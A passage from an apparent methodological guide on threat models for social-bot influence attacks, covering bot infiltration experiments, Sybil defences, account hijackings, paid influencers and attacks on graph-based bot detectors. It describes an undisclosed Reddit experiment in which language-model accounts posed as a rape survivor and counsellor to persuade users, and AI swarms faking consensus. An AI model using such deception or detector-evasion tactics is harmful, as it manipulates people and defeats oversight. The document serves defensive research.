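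Research datasets can make it unclear whether a percentage of bots refers to a community or a whole platform. If a graph of 10,000 users contains everyone in one discussion group, 5 per cent means 500 accounts. But the graph may be a sample from a platform of 100 million. If the attacker has to control 5 per cent of the whole platform to appear at that rate in the sample, the 500 bots in the experiment represent five million accounts.

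## Estimate how many real users the accounts will reach

An attacker with 1,000 bot accounts can make each of them follow all the others, which creates 999,000 links but no human audience. A threat model therefore needs to estimate both the number of bot accounts and infiltration, the extent to which real users follow or befriend the bots.

More accounts let the attacker approach more people, but they don't let the attacker choose who accepts. Suppose an attack works only if a bot befriends 20 particular people, and each has an 80 per cent chance of accepting, independently of the others. All 20 would accept about 1 per cent of the time. If the chance were 19 per cent, the acceptance rate for random strangers in a 2011 Facebook experiment, the attack would have practically no chance of working. At that rate, the same bot could still expect to make 20 friends by sending about 100 requests.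 A threat model should therefore state whether the attacker needs a certain number of real contacts or particular people.

### Early defences assumed few links between fake and real accounts

Security researchers call fake identities under one operator's control "Sybils", and many early defences against them rely on real contacts being hard to gain. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) assumes that an attacker can create many identities but few links from them to real users. The defence is designed for peer-to-peer systems, in which users' computers serve each other without a central operator. A link in its network joins two people with a strong connection, such as colleagues or relatives, who trust each other not to launch a Sybil attack.

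In SybilGuard, each account traces a route of fixed length through the network. Every real account pairs up its links at random in advance, so all routes that arrive by a given link leave by the link paired with it. A real user accepts a newcomer if their routes cross. A fake account's route can reach the real users only through a fake-to-real link, and routes that enter through the same link follow the same path afterward. With $g$ fake-to-real links and routes of length $w$, a real user will, with high probability, accept at most $g \times w$ fake accounts.

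For a network of a million users, Yu and colleagues set $w$ at about 2,000. Each fake-to-real link could then let in up to 2,000 fakes, so 500 links would raise the limit to a million, which is too high to offer any protection.

In *SybilFrame*, Gao, Gong and colleagues (2015) tested how many links between fake and real accounts it takes to defeat later defences of this kind. They took a Facebook graph of 4,039 users, made a copy of it to serve as the fake accounts, and added random links between the two halves. Each defence started with one known real account and one known fake. Once there were more than 3,000 fake-to-real links (an average of less than one per fake account at that threshold), a defence called SybilBelief classified fewer than half of the accounts correctly, and two others, SybilLimit and SybilInfer, labelled every fake account as real.

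### The Facebook experiment of 2011

Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues (2011), in *The Socialbot Network*, measured how many real users would accept friend requests from bots. They ran 102 bots on Facebook for eight weeks, with approval from their university's ethics board. The bots first sent requests to 5,053 randomly chosen users, of whom 976 (19.3 per cent) accepted. The acceptance rate was 22.3 per cent for bots with female profiles and 15.9 per cent for those with male profiles. Over the next six weeks, the bots sent requests to 3,517 friends of their new friends, and 1,921 of these (54.6 per cent) accepted. The rate rose with the number of mutual friends, up to about 80 per cent.

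The paper reports that 3,055 of 8,570 requests were accepted, but its two phases add up to only 2,897. The total may include some of the 331 requests that real users sent to the bots. With either total, each bot made about 30 real friends on average, far more than the older defences could tolerate. Wang and Gong started their Facebook attack with only two and a half real friends per bot, about a twelfth as many, so their assumption was modest compared with what bots achieved in 2011.

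The acceptance rates may not hold for all users, because the random sample left out people who had no friends on Facebook or hid their list of friends, and users with more friends were more likely to accept. Boshmaf and colleagues attribute the rise from 19 to 55 per cent to mutual friends, but part of it could come from a difference in who received the requests. Everyone in the second phase was a friend of somebody who had already accepted a stranger, and the friends of such people may be more open to strangers anyway.

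Facebook blocked 20 of the bots, all with female profiles, after users reported them as spam. Facebook had 750 million users at the time, and its defences and its users' habits may have changed in the 15 years since. A threat model written now can use 19 and 55 per cent as scenarios, but not as measurements of the current platform.

Yu and colleagues designed SybilGuard for networks where a link means that two people would vouch for each other, and they distinguish such links from friendships in places like online chat rooms. The experiment doesn't refute SybilGuard on the networks it was designed for, but it shows that a Facebook friendship is a poor substitute for that kind of trust. Boshmaf and colleagues conclude that systems should not use Facebook's network to identify fake accounts elsewhere.

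### Later experiments on Twitter

Following someone on Twitter takes less commitment than accepting a friend request on Facebook, and bots gained more contacts on Twitter. Hosseini Moghaddam, Khademi and Abbaspour (2019), in *Does Homophily Make Socialbots More Influential?*, ran 256 Twitter bots in two phases of 40 days. The 128 bots in the second phase received 27,537 follows from 24,845 different users, an average of 215 follows per bot.

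The average depended heavily on whom the bots followed. Bots that followed random users and showed no shared interests ended with an average of 80 followers. Bots that approached people close to them in the network, such as followers of their followers, averaged 136. Adding signs of shared interest, such as liking or resharing a person's posts, raised this to 209. None of the group averages reaches 215, perhaps because some users had stopped following the bots by the end.

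These figures are numbers of followers gained, not shares of the people approached, so they are not directly comparable with Facebook's 19 per cent. Many of the followers may also have paid little attention to the bots. Each bot in the second phase began by following accounts that followed more than 5,000 others. If such an account followed back, the bot's posts competed with those of thousands of other accounts.

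In an earlier study, *Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter* (2014), Freitas, Ghosh and colleagues ran 120 bots for 30 days. When the bots approached a random group of users, how often they posted and followed people mattered most to their success. Gender and profile picture could matter more when the bots concentrated on one type of user. Bots that shared a target group also followed each other at the start, so their raw follower counts included other bots. Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues excluded such followers from their counts, and anyone estimating infiltration should do the same.

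In 2014, Twitter suspended 38 of the 120 bots in 30 days, equivalent to a constant removal rate of about 1.3 per cent a day. It suspended none of the 256 bots in the later study. In late 2025, X removed the accounts behind bought engagement at about 4.8 per cent a day. Accounts that sell engagement differ from carefully run research bots, but the higher rate is a reason not to apply the old survival figures to X.

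### Eighteen million links, about two million people

The largest count of fake-to-real links comes from the graph of 21 million Twitter users that Wang and Gong later attacked. Gao and colleagues found that 18,414,469 of its 265 million links, about 7 per cent, joined a fake account to a real one, an average of 127 for each of the 145,156 fake accounts. This count seems to prove the early defences wrong, but how much we can infer from it about an attacker's reach depends on how Gao and colleagues counted the links.

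They started from a 2009 crawl of Twitter and kept only mutual follows, because an attacker can easily create one-way follows. But this also excludes real users who followed a bot that didn't follow them, even though those users could see its posts. And a mutual follow doesn't record who followed first, so real users may have started some of the 18 million.

Gao and colleagues labeled the accounts by checking later which ones Twitter had suspended. They treated suspended accounts as fake and active ones as real, and set aside 1.9 million that no longer existed. These labels are imperfect because Twitter also suspends real people and misses some fakes. Of the 100 accounts their detector ranked most suspicious, 71 were suspended, and a manual check found that 24 of the other 29 were probably malicious too.

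The links are also spread very unevenly around the average of 127. About 16 per cent of the fake accounts had 90 per cent of the fake-to-real links, or roughly 700 each. The other 84 per cent averaged about 15. Even 15 may be too high for a typical bot, because the graph contains only the largest connected group of mutual followers, which leaves out any bot that nobody followed back. The original crawl was much larger. *Structure-based Sybil Detection in Social Networks via Local Rule-based Propagation* (2018) tests a detector on what appears to be a fuller version, with 41.7 million users and 1.2 billion links. Dividing the number of links in one version by the number of users in the other will give the wrong average.

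About 90 per cent of the real users had no link to any fake account, and 3 per cent of them had 90 per cent of the fake-to-real links. Gao and colleagues suspect that these were celebrities who follow back anyone who follows them. The 18.4 million links therefore reached only about 1.9 million real users, or 13 for each fake account. In the 2019 experiment, where the bots' followers overlapped little, the figure was 194. The two studies count different kinds of link, but competition among the 145,156 fake accounts for the same receptive users probably explains much of the gap. An attacker who doubles the number of bots may therefore reach far less than double the audience.

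The graph also combines the accounts of every operator on Twitter at the time, so 18 million is not an estimate of what one attacker can achieve. The graph is better evidence of how well detectors work. SybilBelief labelled every account on it as fake. The detector that Gao and colleagues built for such networks caught 51 per cent of the fakes (about 74,000) but wrongly flagged 4.2 per cent of the real users (about 800,000).

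Anyone reusing the dataset should check the labels again. Wang and Gong treat only about 2.6 million of its users as known to be real and leave most of the rest unlabelled, so a percentage of "real users" in their study is calculated from a very different base.

### From a follow to a changed belief

A follow gives a bot a chance of being seen, and an attacker who wants to change beliefs needs two more steps. The number of people whose belief changes because of a message, $C$, is roughly

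$$C = U \times s \times p$$

where $U$ is the number of different real users whom the bots can reach, $s$ is the share of them who notice the message, and $p$ is the share of those whose belief changes because of it. If 1,000 bots each gained 194 followers, as in the 2019 experiment, and none of the followers overlapped, $U$ would be 194,000. With invented values of 10 per cent for $s$ and 1 per cent for $p$, the message would change the beliefs of about 190 people. Overlap would reduce this number.

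A bot can reach users who don't follow it. The platform may recommend its posts to them, or they may see its reply under a celebrity's post. Both routes depend on how the platform ranks posts and how other people react to them. A high view count doesn't prove that either route has worked, since attackers can buy views.

In *Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks*, Guenon des Mesnards, Hunter and colleagues (2018) used a model to estimate how much bots shift users' opinions. They collected Twitter discussions of events such as the 2016 US presidential debates, identified bots, and calculated where users' opinions would settle with and without them. In the model, a small number of bots shifted opinion by a non-trivial amount in some networks and had little effect in others, depending on how active the bots were and whom they were connected to. The model assumes that people's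 opinions respond to what their contacts post, so its results aren't evidence that the bots persuaded anyone.

Two studies looked for such evidence by combining surveys with data about the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts. Its employees wrote much of the material themselves, so it was probably a more capable attacker than a simple bot network.

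*Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's Impact on the Political Attitudes and Behaviors of American Twitter Users in Late 2017* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2020) followed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter. It compared people who had interacted with IRA accounts with similar people who had not, and found no evidence of a substantial effect on any of six measures of political attitudes and behaviour over one month. The people most likely to interact with the accounts were frequent users with a strong interest in politics, whose contacts mostly shared their views, so there was probably little room to polarise them further.

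*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US Election and Its Relationship to Attitudes and Voting Behavior* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked repeated surveys of 1,496 Americans to their Twitter feeds. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to posts from the Russian accounts, and strong Republicans saw the most. In the last month of the campaign, respondents could have seen about 4 posts a day from these accounts on average, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

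Both studies are good evidence against large effects on the average user, but neither could have detected a small one. If the campaign had changed one vote in a thousand, a sample of 1,496 people would contain only one or two of the affected voters. Exposure was also concentrated in a small group, and 1 per cent of the sample is only about 15 people, too few to estimate the effect of heavy exposure reliably. "Exposure" means that a post could have appeared in someone's feed, whether or not the person read it. Neither study assigned exposure at random, so an unmeasured difference between the groups might have hidden an effect.

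Bail and colleagues studied late 2017, so their results can't show whether the IRA influenced the 2016 election. Eady and colleagues covered the election, but only on Twitter, while the IRA was also active on Facebook and Instagram. A campaign can also have effects that no survey of its audience would detect, for instance if journalists quote its posts or politicians respond to them.

The main lesson for a threat model is that exposure is concentrated in a few users. In the old Twitter graph, 3 per cent of real users had most of the links to fake accounts, and in 2016, 1 per cent of users had most of the exposure. A study therefore needs a reason to spread the bots' contacts evenly over the population. If it does, its bots will reach many people who in practice see little from fake accounts, and it will understate how often the attacker reaches the same few people again.

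### What language models change

Language models can write an endless number of posts and reply to each person individually. They could raise any of the three factors in the formula, but the evidence for each is very different.

Better writing alone may not attract many more followers, so it may not raise $U$ much. Half of the 2014 bots only reposted other people's tweets. The others also posted text from a program that chained words together according to how often they followed each other in a sample, and its sentences were often unfinished. According to Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues, the choice of method made little difference to the bots' success. Poor writing was therefore probably not what kept most people from following them. But those bots couldn't hold a conversation, and a language model that replies sensibly for weeks might do better.

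The best-known field evidence on $p$ comes from an experiment on Reddit. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran accounts that posted comments written by language models in r/changemyview, a community where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Users award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their mind. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some tailored to personal details that another model had inferred from the user's earlier posts. In a draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers reported that the comments earned deltas three to six times as often as those of human users.

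The community's members and moderators didn't know about the experiment until it was over. The community bans undisclosed AI comments, and some of the accounts had claimed to be a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. The researchers replied that the university's ethics committee had reviewed the study, that a person had checked every comment before it appeared, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The moderators filed a complaint and asked the university to block publication. Reddit called the experiment morally and legally wrong and announced legal action. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

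The draft never went through peer review. The human comments in the comparison came from ordinary users, who differ in effort and timing, rather than from writers the researchers assigned at random. A delta also records only that someone reported a change of mind at the time, not whether it lasted.

Even if the result is right, it applies to attentive readers. People who post in r/changemyview have asked for counterarguments, so $s$ was close to 1, whereas people scrolling through a feed have not asked for them. In the earlier example, raising $p$ sixfold would increase the number of changed beliefs from about 190 to about 1,160. But if only 1 per cent of the followers noticed the message instead of 10 per cent, the number would fall to about 116, which is below the original 190.

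*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, warns of a different route, in which groups of AI-run accounts keep stable identities, remember earlier conversations and coordinate while appearing independent. Such accounts could join a community and make it seem that many of its members agree. This might persuade people whom no single argument would, and might also attract attention, since people tend to notice what seems popular. The article forecasts what these systems could do, and doesn't measure how many people they have reached or persuaded.

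The field evidence from 2026 doesn't yet fill that gap. Meta caught the Iranian network before it had a real audience, which fits the view that attention is hard to get but is weak evidence about networks that Meta missed. The coordinated bursts on Moltbook can't show whether they would have attracted people's attention, because the site's members are AI agents.

A threat model that includes language models should therefore estimate attention separately from persuasion. It is reasonable to assume that replies will be persuasive where people have asked for a discussion. For posts in a feed, the estimate needs evidence that real users will see them, which good writing alone does not provide.

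## Decide whether hijacked or hired influential accounts belong in the model

An attacker who gets hold of a famous account gains all its followers at once. Microsoft's account on X has about 13 million. At the rate of the 2019 Twitter experiment, 1,000 bots would reach at most 194,000 people, about 1.5% as many. Giving the attacker one such account can therefore change a study's result more than adding thousands of bots.

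Studies often assume, without discussing it, that the attacker can control influential accounts. They let the attacker control any $k$ users, then choose the $k$ who would do the most damage. With $k = 10$, that may mean taking over ten celebrities at once. Models that alter $k$ users' opinions make this assumption unless they restrict the choice, as Ma and colleagues do by ruling out accounts with many links. A model that includes influential accounts should count them separately from the bots and state how the attacker gets access, what access costs, how often attempts succeed and how long access lasts.

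### Twitter's staff tools, July 2020

On 15 July 2020, attackers deceived several Twitter employees by phone and used their credentials to reach the company's internal support tools. According to Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020), they targeted 130 accounts, tweeted from 45, opened the private messages of 36 and downloaded the data of 7. The tweets promised to double any bitcoin people sent. The Justice Department's *Three Individuals Charged For Alleged Roles In Twitter Hack* (2020) alleges that the scam received more than 400 transfers worth over \$100,000.

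The attackers posted for about two hours. Within about three hours of the first scam tweets, Twitter believed it had returned the accounts to their owners. Meanwhile, it stopped many other users from tweeting or changing their passwords, so the attack also disrupted people whose accounts the attackers never touched.

The scam took only about \$2,200 for each account that tweeted. That figure reflects one crude scam, and 45 prominent accounts could have done more harm with a different message. Even this scam could have taken more, since the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it had blocked over 1,000 further transfers worth more than \$280,000.

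Accounts of the case often include larger sums that don't measure what the Twitter scam took. Joseph James O'Connor, a British participant, pleaded guilty in 2023 and received a five-year sentence, which also covered a separate theft of cryptocurrency worth about \$794,000, according to the IRS's *U.K. citizen sentenced to five years for cybercrime offenses* (2023). British prosecutors later obtained an order to recover 42 bitcoin from him, worth \$5.4 million at the time of the order, according to KSL's *UK Twitter hacker who breached Obama's account ordered to repay \$5.4 million*.

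The case also shows why a budget of $k$ accounts can mislead. Breaking into the support tools was the hard part, and after that each extra account probably took the attackers little effort. A study that gives its attacker dozens of famous accounts at once in effect assumes a break-in at the platform. Even a break-in may not give the attacker every account they want. The White House said that extra safeguards had protected President Trump's account.

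Some of the attackers sold access to others. O'Connor agreed to pay \$10,000 for one account. The same amount would have bought 100,000 phone verifications for bots at ten cents each.

### The SEC's account, January 2024

The takeover of the US Securities and Exchange Commission's account on X is the best-documented case of a single hijacked account, because the SEC (2024) published a timeline. Shortly after 4 pm on 9 January 2024, an attacker got in by taking control of the phone number linked to the account. At 4:11, the attacker falsely announced that the SEC had approved exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin and let people invest in it through the stock market. The attacker also published and then deleted a second post, and liked two posts by other accounts.

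SEC staff issued the first official denial from the account of the agency's chair at 4:26, only 15 minutes after the false announcement. They believe the attacker lost access between 4:40 and 5:30, so the attacker controlled the hijacked account for roughly 40 to 90 minutes.

That was long enough to move the price of bitcoin, which rose by more than \$1,000 after the post and fell by more than \$2,000 after the correction, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced in Hack of SEC X Account*. These are changes in the price of one bitcoin, so they don't measure how much traders lost or the conspirators gained.

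Eric Council Jr., who helped take over the phone number, pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison. He admitted receiving about \$50,000 for such work, so an attacker without the necessary skill can pay someone who has it. The sum may cover several jobs, so it can't be taken as the price of hijacking the SEC's account.

The attacker also benefited because the SEC's account had no multi-factor authentication. X's support staff had turned it off in July 2023 at the SEC's request, and nobody had turned it back on. An attacker who needed a different agency's account that afternoon might have failed.

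### Two takeovers in 2026

On 23 July 2026, attackers used the X account of Vlad Tenev, chief executive of the brokerage Robinhood, to promote a new cryptocurrency token called Vladhood. They claimed it was an official mascot and would soon trade on Robinhood. NDTV Profit's *Robinhood CEO's X Account Hacked To Promote Fake Vladhood Memecoin* (2026) reports that the token's market value climbed to about \$10 million, then fell below \$5 million after Robinhood removed the post and issued a warning. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, so buyers may have spent far less than \$10 million. Wallets that analysts identified as belonging to insiders reportedly made over \$1 million, but no public evidence connects them to the hijackers. The takeover was brief, but Robinhood did not say in its warning exactly how long it lasted or how the attackers got in.

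Attackers also took over Microsoft's main X account in 2026 to promote a token named after Clippy, the paperclip assistant in old versions of Office. The hijacked account followed an account posing as Clippy and reposted its message. *Hackeři ovládli účet Microsoftu. Clippy měl nalákat 13 milionů lidí na krypto*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz, says the attackers held the account for several tens of minutes and that Microsoft had not disclosed how they got in. Microsoft confirmed the unauthorised access. The press reports give no figure for victims' losses.

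The attackers made one of the best-known accounts on X follow the impostor, giving it an incoming link that a bot-only attacker could not have created. X later suspended the impostor, so the link was useful only for a short time.

The attackers also posted a fake apology in Microsoft's name, according to TechRadar's *Hackers hijacked Microsoft's X account for a scam*. Windows Central's *Hackers hijacked Microsoft's X account to promote a Clippy cryptocurrency* reported the apology as the company's own. People can thus go on believing an attacker's posts after the attacker loses control of the account, so a threat model should estimate separately how long the attacker can post and how long people believe the posts.

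Both 2026 cases rest on company statements and press reports, while the 2020 and 2024 cases are also supported by guilty pleas. The 2026 cases are good evidence that takeovers still happen, but weaker evidence of how attackers get in or how long they keep access.

### Paying people who already have an audience

Hiring an influential person works differently from stealing an account. In September 2024, US prosecutors charged Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva, two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT, with conspiring to launder money and to break the law on registering foreign agents. The Justice Department's *Two RT Employees Indicted for Covertly Funding and Directing U.S. Company* alleges that RT staff used nearly \$10 million to publish videos through a company in Tennessee. Prosecutors didn't name the company, but reporters used details in the indictment to identify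 it as Tenet Media. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted at the time that nobody had confirmed this.

The following account is what prosecutors alleged in an indictment, not a court's finding. Both defendants were at large when the court unsealed the indictment, according to Legal Newsline's *RT employees indicted for covert funding US company spreading pro-Russian messages* (2024).

The company launched in the fall of 2023 and posted nearly 2,000 videos, which drew about 16 million views on YouTube. CBS News' *U.S. says Russia funded media company that paid right-wing influencers millions* reports that one commentator's contract promised \$400,000 a month and a \$100,000 signing bonus for four videos a week, and another's promised \$100,000 for each weekly video. A full year of both contracts would cost about \$10.1 million, slightly more than the sum in the indictment. At ten cents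 each, that sum would have paid for 100 million phone verifications, so whoever approved the spending presumably valued real commentators and their audiences far more than bots.

According to Michigan Public's *How Russian operatives covertly hired U.S. influencers to create viral videos* (2024), prosecutors describe the commentators as unwitting but allege that two of the company's founders knew the money was Russian. If so, a hired person need not share the attacker's aims or even know the attacker exists. But the deception limits what the attacker can ask for. A commentator who believes he works for an ordinary media company may gladly talk about immigration every week but would probably refuse to post an obvious lie.

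The contracts also bought videos for the company's channels, not control of the commentators' own accounts. Kalashnikov allegedly posed as an outside editor and edited some of the content. A study that models hiring by letting the attacker set a person's opinion to any value therefore gives the attacker much more control than these contracts are said to have provided.

### Can a threat model safely leave these accounts out?

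The argument for including influential accounts is that attackers do take them over, and a single post can have large effects. Someone designing a trading system that reads X posts would be reckless to assume that every post on the SEC's account comes from the SEC. The attacks also recur. SC Media's *Microsoft X account hijacked for crypto scam* describes the hijacking as part of a broader trend and mentions an earlier takeover of Microsoft India's account. A month after the Twitter breach, O'Connor took over one of the most visible accounts on TikTok.

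The argument against including hijacked accounts is that takeovers are rare and short, and require skills that running bots does not. The point about skills is the weakest, because attackers can buy them or buy access directly. But buying either is still a separate capability with its own price and risks, including prison, and a budget for bot accounts doesn't automatically cover it.

Whether takeovers are rare depends on whether one counts them across the platform or per account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform has 10,000 influential accounts and attackers take over 20 of them a year. The platform then has a takeover about every 18 days, but a given account has only a 0.2 per cent chance of being taken over in a given year. An attacker who can use any influential account therefore has regular opportunities, while one who needs a particular account may wait a very long time.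 A determined attacker could improve the odds for a chosen target, but we can't tell by how much from the well-known cases, because failed attempts attract little attention.

The O'Connor case suggests that some attackers are flexible about which account they hijack. Before the TikTok takeover, O'Connor and his associates discussed several celebrities they might target, and any of them would probably have been suitable. Studies that pick the $k$ best accounts in a network usually assume that the attacker needs those particular accounts.

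A more serious problem for those studies is how long the attacker must keep control. The control an attack requires can be roughly measured in account-hours, the number of accounts multiplied by the hours each is held. The 2020 breach provided at most about 135 account-hours, from 45 accounts held for up to three hours each. Holding a single account for a week takes 168 account-hours. An attacker in a study who controls ten leading users for 30 days needs 7,200, more than 50 times what the 2020 attackers had after breaking into Twitter itself.

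Account-hours show whether a case can serve as a precedent for a study, but they don't measure harm, since the SEC hijacker needed only one post and a few minutes. The SEC takeover is a precedent for a brief shock, such as a false announcement that moves a price. It doesn't support a model in which hijacked celebrity accounts slowly shift their followers' opinions over several months. An attacker can hire celebrities for that long, but hiring costs far more and gives the attacker less control.

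### A rule for deciding

The writer should first state how the attacker gains influence over the network. If the study is about attacks that use only fake accounts, the model should exclude influential accounts, however useful they would be to the attacker. If the study covers a wider range of attackers, how much time the attack needs determines which kind of account to consider, as the table shows.

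| What the attack needs | What to put in the threat model |
|---|---|
| A few posts within about an hour | One hijacked account, tested separately from the bots |
| Dozens of famous accounts for a few hours | A break-in at the platform, stated openly |
| Favourable content for weeks or months | Hired accounts, with a price and an owner who can refuse |
| Full control of chosen top accounts for weeks or months | Nothing, unless the writer has evidence of a comparable case |

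Whether to test a rare attack then depends on its potential harm. If one false post could cause serious damage before anyone corrects it, the writer should test a takeover even without a good estimate of how often takeovers happen. The SEC case suggests starting values of 15 minutes without a correction and up to 90 minutes of control. A longer takeover is worth testing if the account's owner might be asleep or slow to notice. If the harm builds up only over weeks, a brief takeover adds little and the writer can usually leave it out.

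Suppose a study asks whether a fake evacuation order from a city's official account could cause a panic. In several cases, attackers have taken over an official account for long enough to post one, and people could get hurt within minutes, so the takeover belongs in the model. Now suppose another study fixes the opinions of a network's ten best-connected users for 100 days and attributes the resulting shift to "malicious accounts". No attacker in these cases had that much control. The study could keep the experiment as a worst case for testing a defence, but it should drop the claim that an attacker with fake accounts could cause the shift.

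## Check the budgets of attacks on graph classifiers

A published attack on a graph classifier usually has a budget, such as 5 per cent of the links or one link per target. To check whether that budget is realistic, a reader needs to know how a link changes a classification, who could make that link on a real platform, and how many accounts the attack would take.

### How neighbours change a classification

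The attacks in this section target graph neural networks, which label an account partly from its neighbours' data. The step that brings in this data is called neighbour aggregation. Ma and colleagues write one layer of such a network as

$$H_i^{(l)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N_i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_l\, H_j^{(l-1)}\Big)$$

Here $H_i^{(l)}$ is a list of numbers describing account $i$ after layer $l$. Before the first layer, it holds the account's own features. $N_i$ contains the account and its neighbours, $\alpha_{ij}$ sets how much neighbour $j$ counts, $W_l$ holds weights learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. After the last layer, the list has one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

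In a graph convolutional network (GCN), a common type, $\alpha_{ij}$ can be $1/d_i$, where $d_i$ is the number of accounts in $N_i$, so the layer takes a plain average. If a real user has 20 neighbours and five bots join them, the average covers 26 accounts, including the user's own, and the bots supply 19 per cent of it. If the user has 20,000 neighbours, the same five bots supply 0.025 per cent, although an attack budget counts five links in both cases.

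A GCN can also weight each neighbour by $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, so neighbours with many links count for less. A bot with 200 neighbours then has about a sixth as much weight with a given user as a bot with five. A second layer repeats the step with the updated lists, so data can travel across two links.

### Which links the classifier reads

The formula doesn't specify who counts as a neighbour when links have a direction. Suppose a bot follows a real user, Ana. If the classifier uses incoming links, it averages over the accounts that follow Ana, so the bot affects her classification, as it also does if the classifier ignores direction. But if the classifier uses only outgoing links, it averages over the accounts Ana follows, and the bot's follow doesn't affect her classification.

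Extra layers don't help the attacker in that last case. The classifier would use data from the people Ana follows, then from the people they follow, and it would reach a bot only if some real user along the way had followed one. If the classifier reads incoming links, extra layers do help, because a bot that follows one of Ana's followers also slightly affects Ana's classification.

Ma and colleagues derived a score that puts numbers on this. For a GCN that averages, and under some simplifying assumptions, the expected harm from altering account $i$'s features is proportional to

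$$I_i = \sum_j [M^L]_{ji}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $[M^L]_{ji}$ is the probability that a random walk of $L$ steps from account $j$ ends at account $i$. At each step, the walk moves to one of the accounts in the current account's average, with equal probability. Take one layer and a bot that follows 200 people, each with 20 other followers. If the classifier reads incoming links, each person's average covers 22 accounts, and the 200 people contribute 200/22, or about 9.1, to the bot's score. If it reads only outgoing links and nobody follows the bot, they contribute zero.

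The rule reverses when the attacker wants the bot itself to pass as human. The bot's own follows then matter if the classifier uses outgoing links or ignores direction, and its followers matter if the classifier uses incoming links.

Mukherjee and colleagues provide some evidence on this in *BOCLOAK*. They looked at how BotRGCN, a bot detector that handles different types of link separately, classified the bots in TwiBot-22, a dataset of a million Twitter accounts. They say that a single human follower can mislead a detector in 81.5 per cent of cases, but the counts in their chart give a lower figure. Of the bots with at least one human follower, the detector missed 4,590 and caught 1,885, a miss rate of 71 per cent. Of the bots that followed at least one human, it missed 1,036 and caught 342, a miss rate of 75 per cent. The detector therefore missed bots that followed humans, which a bot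 can do alone, about as often as it missed bots that humans followed, which a bot can't bring about alone. These associations don't show what would happen if a bot gained one more link of either kind.

### What each attack permits

The table compares four kinds of attack. Nettack is the 2018 attack by Zügner and colleagues. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler and colleagues, 2021) introduced PR-BCD to rewrite links in very large graphs.

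| Attack | What the attacker may change | What a bot-only attacker lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack | Links and features involving a chosen set of attacker nodes | Real users' consent to new links, and control of any attacker node that is a real user |
| PR-BCD | Any links, up to a total for the whole graph | Control of links between real users |
| Node injection | New accounts, their links and their features | Real users' consent to incoming or mutual links, and an account history |
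| Ma and colleagues (2020) | The features of a few existing accounts, excluding the best connected | Control of those accounts |

Mukherjee and colleagues cite Nettack as an example of attacks that can change any links and features within a budget. That is a little unfair, because in the original paper every change must involve an attacker node. PR-BCD has no such rule, so an attacker with only bot accounts could make the changes PR-BCD selects only if every selected link happened to start at a bot.

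Ma and colleagues' attack does not add or delete links. In their tests, the attacker changed the features of 1 per cent of the nodes and could not alter the 10 per cent with the most links (30 per cent in a stricter version). Each altered node received the same small change to 2 per cent of its features. The attacker saw neither the model's settings nor its predictions. But the researchers used averaged information from the model itself to decide which features to change and in which direction, as a substitute for an attacker's knowledge of the subject.

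On the citation network Cora, with the top 10 per cent off limits, the attack cut one classifier's accuracy from 86.2 to 52.7 per cent, the largest drop in the study. A GCN's accuracy on the same network fell only from 85.6 to 78.5 per cent.

Much of the larger drop came from choosing the right nodes. When the nodes were picked at random, the first classifier still had 68.8 per cent accuracy, a drop about half as large. The random result better represents an attacker who can't choose which accounts to control. But it still overstates what a bot-only attacker could do, because a randomly chosen paper in a citation network already has real links, which a new bot lacks.

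Later work kept these limits. In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, Ma, Deng and Mei (2021) cap both the number of altered nodes and the number of links each node can have. Their example is an attacker who hacks selected social media users and changes their demographic details, which this report classes as using hijacked accounts. In *GAIM*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) use the same two caps, add a limit on altered features, and say that avoiding important nodes makes the attack practical. Their graph is undirected, and the attacker again alters existing nodes.

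### A 5 per cent budget as a number of accounts

Suppose a network has 100,000 users and 2 million follows. A budget of 5 per cent allows 100,000 changes. Five hundred bots could make that many changes on X within a day by each following 200 accounts, so the budget looks realistic for an attacker of modest size.

The next table shows which follows those bots could make, if the 500 bots are among the 100,000 users.

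| Possible follow | Number | Share of all possible follows |
|---|---|---|
| From a bot to any account | 50 million | 0.5% |
| From a real user to a bot | 50 million | 0.5% |
| From one real user to another | 9.9 billion | 99% |

An attacker who can rewrite any link can change links in all three rows, while the bots control only those in the first. The bots can't delete follows between real users. With 100,000 deletions, the unrestricted attacker could remove every follower of 5,000 average users.

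The bots' influence depends on how they spread their follows. If the bots spread them evenly, each real user gains about one bot follower, which makes up 4.5 per cent of the average in a one-layer GCN that uses incoming links. If all 500 bots follow the same 200 people, each of those people has 500 bot followers and 20 real ones, and the bots make up 96 per cent of the average. Both attacks use the full budget, so a study should limit the number of changes per target as well as the total, and justify the per-target limit by what the platform would tolerate.

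On a network of mutual friendships, the same number of actions produces fewer links. At the 19 per cent acceptance rate of the 2011 Facebook experiment, 100,000 friend requests would produce about 19,000 friendships. Making 100,000 friendships would take about 526,000 requests, or more than 1,000 per bot.

A percentage budget can be converted into a bot-only budget in this way. The new budget should state the number of bots, the follows per bot, the maximum number of bots that may follow one target, and the number of real users expected to follow back.

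### Can new accounts do more harm than rewritten links?

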